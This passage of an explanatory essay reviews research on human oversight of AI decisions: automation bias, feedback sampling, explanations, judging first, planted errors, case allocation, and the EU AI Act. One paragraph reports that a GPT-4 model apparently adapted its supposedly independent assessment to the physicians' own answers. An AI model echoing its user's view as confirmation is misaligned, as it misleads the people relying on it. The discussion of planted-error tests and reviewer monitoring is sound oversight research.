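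Experience helped a great deal, but even the experts misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Comparing these figures overstates the harm of wrong suggestions, because the correct ones probably raised accuracy above what participants would have achieved alone. No group saw early failures, so the experiment can't show how much the ten successes contributed. The West Point cadets had received instruction in AI and were less prone to automation bias than the public, but the instruction was not randomly assigned. The case for training is therefore plausible but weaker than training's popularity suggests.

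### Feedback on past decisions

Feedback lets an overseer check her beliefs about a system against what happened. The physicians who treated imaginary patients got feedback after every decision and still believed the AI's useless labels, because their treatment choices made the labels look accurate. An organisation can avoid this problem by having someone independently check a random sample of outputs, including those the overseer accepted.

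The sample doesn't have to be large to expose a serious mistake. If a system errs 10 percent of the time, a random sample of 50 outputs has a 97 percent chance of containing at least two errors. If the system errs 2 percent of the time, the chance is 26 percent. An overseer who believes the lower rate should start to doubt it after one sample with two or more errors, and after two or three samples she should have a good idea which rate is closer.

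The European Data Protection Supervisor points out that sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their own case. It suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system has low confidence. This uncovers more errors to learn from, but an overseer who sees only the difficult cases will think the system is worse than it is, unless someone also tells her the error rate across all cases.

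Knowing the error rate corrects an overseer's threshold for objecting. To get better at spotting errors, she also has to see them and learn what she could have noticed. Feedback could also include her own record. Among the radiologists, those with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Those beliefs were not randomly assigned, so a trial would be needed to establish whether correcting them brings the same gain.

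### Explanations

An explanation gives the overseer more evidence about an output. She becomes better at telling right outputs from wrong ones if the explanation reveals a fault, but she may trust every output more, including the wrong ones, if it merely sounds competent.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and, as part of its explanation, listed those it had recognised in a picture of the meal. Its suggestion was wrong for a quarter of the meals because it had missed the one highest in carbohydrates. Participants could have caught the error by comparing the list with the picture, but they found the right ingredient in only 8 percent of those meals, compared with 49 percent for people who worked without the AI.

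No group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations made things worse. It does show that people can fail to use the evidence they need even when it is on the screen. Also showing the AI's confidence level when it was unsure made no significant difference.

Explanations have also failed to protect professionals from AI errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The sepsis review cites a randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed less accurately with a systematically biased AI, and explanations did not fully offset the loss of accuracy.

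Other research found that explanations can reduce over-reliance. According to the Supervisor's paper, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people valued explanations most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and there was money at stake. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which similarly concluded that explanations help when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check.

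The clinicians' easy explanations misled them, so besides being simple, an explanation has to make errors easier to see. If a navigation program draws its route on a map, a driver can see that the route crosses a river where there is no bridge. If a credit program lists income and payment history as its main reasons for refusing a loan, a bank clerk still doesn't know whether it weighed them correctly. This explanation may be accurate and easy to read, but it gives the clerk almost no help in deciding whether to override the refusal.

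### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca and colleagues also tested three "cognitive forcing functions", procedures that made people think before accepting a suggestion. Participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose an ingredient themselves and then decide whether to change it.

| | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
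|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing procedures made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions but didn't improve their overall accuracy. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, participants chose the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time without forcing and 67 percent with it. Forcing therefore made them disagree with the AI about 5 percentage points more often when it was right, compared with 16 points more often when it was wrong. This suggests that they got somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones and also became more willing to disagree in general, though a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others.

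The three procedures did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than the other two. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested that procedure alone. The trial randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge classroom scenarios before seeing an AI's advice, after seeing it, or without it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished every task. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed low engagement. Participants had to choose both the right response and the right reason for it.

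When the advice was misleading, people who judged first were right 53.5 percent of the time, and those who saw the advice first were right 37.3 percent of the time. The first group adopted the bad advice completely in 25.8 percent of cases, compared with 46.8 percent for the second. When the advice was correct, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 65.2 and 66.2 percent. Judging first therefore seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, and not just made them less willing to take advice. It did not make them better at recognising their own mistakes, since both groups were, on average, about 64 percent confident in their wrong answers.

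Half the advice in this experiment was misleading, far more than most organisations would tolerate. Judging first gained 16 points when the advice was wrong and lost 1 point when it was right. If right answers gained and lost count equally, judging first would also help overall with a more accurate system, as long as the AI erred more than about 6 percent of the time. After adjustment for differences between the groups, however, the loss is about 4.5 points, and the AI would have to err more than about 22 percent of the time. The uncertainty interval for the loss runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of 12, so Yan warns against treating the result as proof that judging first makes no difference when the advice is correct.

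A trial with a much better AI found no advantage in judging first. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians diagnosed difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Physicians who consulted it from the start scored 85 percent. Those who judged first scored 75 percent before seeing its output and 82 percent afterwards. The AI alone scored 87 percent. The 3-point difference between the two groups of physicians could be due to chance, with an interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 8 points against it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first (p = 0.026).

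The trial's procedure also had a flaw that other organisations could easily repeat. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the AI, which then produced an assessment meant to be independent. In the transcripts, the AI appeared to adapt its assessment to what the physicians had written. A doctor may mistake her own opinion, repeated back to her, for confirmation, so an organisation that wants two independent views should withhold the doctor's from the AI until both are complete.

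In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who judged first did no better when the AI failed, and possibly worse. Judging first gives an overseer an answer to compare with the AI's, but she still has to know which to trust. The trainee teachers could go back to the scenario and find the detail that the bad advice left out. Physicians may not be able to settle a disagreement that way by listening to a heart sound again.

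### Planted errors

For years, airports have used threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they found or missed one. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends planting errors in a similar way for overseers of automated decisions, to keep them alert and give them feedback, but cites no trial figures on how much this helps.

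Planted errors also make threats more common, which affects how readily people report them. In later experiments on simulated luggage searches, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that making targets rare mainly changed people's threshold for reporting them, not their ability to tell them from harmless objects. Brief periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold when targets became rare again. These experiments are evidence that planted errors can make people report more, including more false alarms. To also make screeners better at telling threats from harmless objects, the feedback would have to teach them what they had overlooked.

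AI companies could plant errors in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding errors to an agent's output and treating a missed one as a sign that the overseer needs a break, a different task or more training. They don't report testing this. For instance, a coding team might take a plan awaiting a developer's approval and add a command that deletes a customer database, making sure the command can't run even if the developer approves it.

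Measuring one reviewer's performance takes many planted errors. If she catches 16 of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 56 to 94 percent. If she catches 80 of 100, it runs from about 71 to 87 percent. The team must also record how often she rejects outputs known to be correct. The team can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. If everyone on the team shares a false belief about what a dangerous command looks like, they will all recognize the planted errors as dangerous but may still miss real ones.

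### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

Drawing on their experiment with radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues argue that unless radiologists can learn to stop double counting evidence, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the rest along with its predictions, although showing them the predictions added very little.

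Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, and the AI is confident about 700 of them. On those 700, the AI errs 2 percent of the time and a radiologist errs 8 percent of the time. On the other 300, the AI errs 30 percent of the time and the radiologist 15 percent.

| Who decides | Errors on the 700 scans | Errors on the 300 scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 14 | 90 | 104 |
| Radiologist alone | 56 | 45 | 101 |
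| AI if confident, radiologist if not | 14 | 45 | 59 |

Dividing the work removes 42 percent of the radiologist's errors, and nobody has to combine two opinions. She doesn't need accurate beliefs about the AI, because she never decides whether to override it. But whoever sets the confidence level at which the AI works alone must know how often it is wrong at that level, and one mistake in setting it affects 700 scans.

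The division also depends on the AI reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases, since many can't assess the limits of their own abilities. If a fault made the AI report high confidence in wrong results, the scans it got wrong would not be sent to a radiologist. The hospital could check 5 percent of the 700, but it would expect to find fewer than one error in those 35 scans. If the AI's error rate tripled to 6 percent, the hospital would still expect to find only about two errors, so it might take months to notice the increase.

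If the hospital openly assigns the scans to the AI, the managers who chose the cut-off have to answer for it, even though nobody examines the 14 remaining errors before they affect a patient. If a radiologist instead signs off on the same scans in a few seconds each, she may take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. Madeleine Elish calls people in this position moral crumple zones, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they protect the system's reputation by taking the blame themselves. When the AI reads the scans alone, patients have no doctor they can ask to look again, so the hospital should let them ask for a human reading.

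### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act relies on individuals to oversee high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

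Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but it mentions no other bias. The Danish physicians who gave too little weight to the AI's negative results needed a reminder about underreliance, and an overseer whose prejudices match the system's biases needs to know about those prejudices.

The article doesn't require a person to check every output. It comes closest for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This should catch independent mistakes, but two officers who both believe the system hardly ever errs may confirm the same false match. The EU's data protection law separately restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and rest solely on automated processing, so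 a hospital or bank that leaves cases to an AI alone would have to take that into account.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that entered into force on July 27, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

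Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the awareness duty puts too much of the responsibility on providers. A provider can design a clear screen and write a warning, but the deployer sets the caseload and decides what happens to someone who overrides the system. They also doubt that authorities can enforce a duty to enable awareness. An inspector can check whether the manual contains a warning, but can't easily tell whether an overseer has it in mind while working. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias itself, and propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people use AI.

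Their criticism fits the experiments. A general warning produces awareness, and the evidence for warnings is some of the weakest. A standard could instead require a provider to show that typical overseers catch a stated share of realistic errors and wrongly reject no more than a stated share of correct outputs. An inspector could check such a test, and the provider could pass it with better explanations, a different procedure or a better system.

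Spatola reports that the US states of Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing rules for public agencies, including inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review. He worries that legislators will assume that a person who is present is exercising judgement. He also cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a human formally makes.

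### What organisations assume about oversight

The people who design oversight can also hold mistaken beliefs. The European Data Protection Supervisor examines twelve common assumptions about oversight. Two are about the technology: that systems will operate only under the conditions their designers expected, and that they will hand over unusual cases. Seven are about how people and systems interact, including that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that people and machines work better together, and that a human check can make up for a poor system. The last three are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and have suitable intentions.

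The paper illustrates most of these assumptions with failures. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia, the Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume.

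Like Melissa Beebe with the sepsis alert, these overseers would have gained little from a better understanding of the system's accuracy. The false belief that mattered belonged to anyone who assumed that, because the advisers had formal power, someone was correcting errors.

The cases come from failures, so they can't show how often each assumption is wrong. The Supervisor's paper also states that it doesn't represent the institution's policy. But it gives organisations a practical list of things to check. For instance, an auditor could ask how many overrides managers reversed last year, or whether staff who frequently override the system receive worse appraisals.

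### Does an oversight requirement make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green makes a stronger objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 such policies. He argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect, such as judging how good an algorithm's advice is and overriding it when it is wrong. If so, requiring oversight doesn't protect the public, and it can do harm by reassuring people that a flawed or controversial system is safe to use and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the official who approved its output.

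Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed, rather than on a clerk who has a few minutes for each case.

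Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price write that a person may be included in an automated decision to justify it, to treat the people it affects with dignity, to slow the process down, or to take responsibility. By this standard, a welfare officer who listens to a claimant can do something valuable even if she is no better than the algorithm at assessing the claim.

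This reply gives a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't address Green's complaint about safety. An agency that wants claimants to have a hearing should say so, and should not count the hearing as protection against errors unless it has tested whether officers catch them. A hearing also means little if the officer has no power to change the outcome.

Green's claim about what people can do is too general, however. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow risk scores when a fault had made the scores wrong, and about one bail judge in ten did better than the algorithm. These successes support the evidence requirement in his proposal, since an agency with overseers like the Allegheny workers could show that they improve decisions. The agency would have to keep testing them after the system went into use, because overseers who do well in the first month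 may be less careful by the second year.

Laux's institutionalised distrust is another institutional approach. It borrows from democratic theory the idea that people can trust an institution more if its rules are designed with error and self-interest in mind. He proposes that organisations justify each system in detail, rotate overseers, have several people decide together, keep each body's powers narrow, let people challenge decisions in court, and publish how well oversight works. Rotation and group decisions will help most if the people involved hold different beliefs. Laux says that his principles would not guarantee risk-free AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor notes research suggesting that the principles may fail in organisations whose own norms are biased.

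### Proposals that still need trials

Several recent proposals start from the overseer's experience of the work. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with experts in psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks.

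The participants wanted to understand their role and the AI's reasoning, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with colleagues. They sketched screens that would help, and Faas and colleagues used these ideas and a theory of good work design to write twelve considerations for designers. The workshops are evidence of what overseers want, but nobody has yet shown that a screen built on these considerations helps overseers catch more errors. The participants' preference for information about known weak spots matches what the theory recommends.

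*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) addresses the overseer's judgement about values. In the exercises, each participant reads about an AI application, writes down the risks she sees and picks the one she finds most important, then does the same with recommendations. The group reads the notes aloud without comment, and each person chooses someone else's recommendation that she finds especially relevant. Crafa and Scantamburlo tried the exercises in 2024 with a company, a group of AI researchers and a class of students.

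These pilots explored whether the exercises are feasible and engage people. Participants considered an application as a whole and did not check its outputs, so the effect on oversight outcomes remains untested. The exercises could still expose a shared false belief, because everyone commits to a view before hearing the others. They would be less useful to an overseer who has sound values but overestimates the system's accuracy.

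Mitchell and colleagues collect measures for overseeing AI agents, many of them from older research on automation. Developers could group related actions for review or ask an overseer what evidence would change her mind. Employers could schedule regular practice without AI and avoid appointing overseers who benefit when the AI's output is approved. They describe some of their ideas as new, including tracking whether an overseer still asks for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes smoother or easier to skim as the overseer tires. Nobody has tested all the measures together, and the researchers warn that employers could use the monitoring data to judge staff performance.

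These signals would be as ambiguous as a high approval rate, since faster approvals can come from either carelessness or experience. Planting a few harmful requests among the rest would help show which it is, provided the developer knows her employer does this and missing one leads to a break or more training instead of a reprimand.
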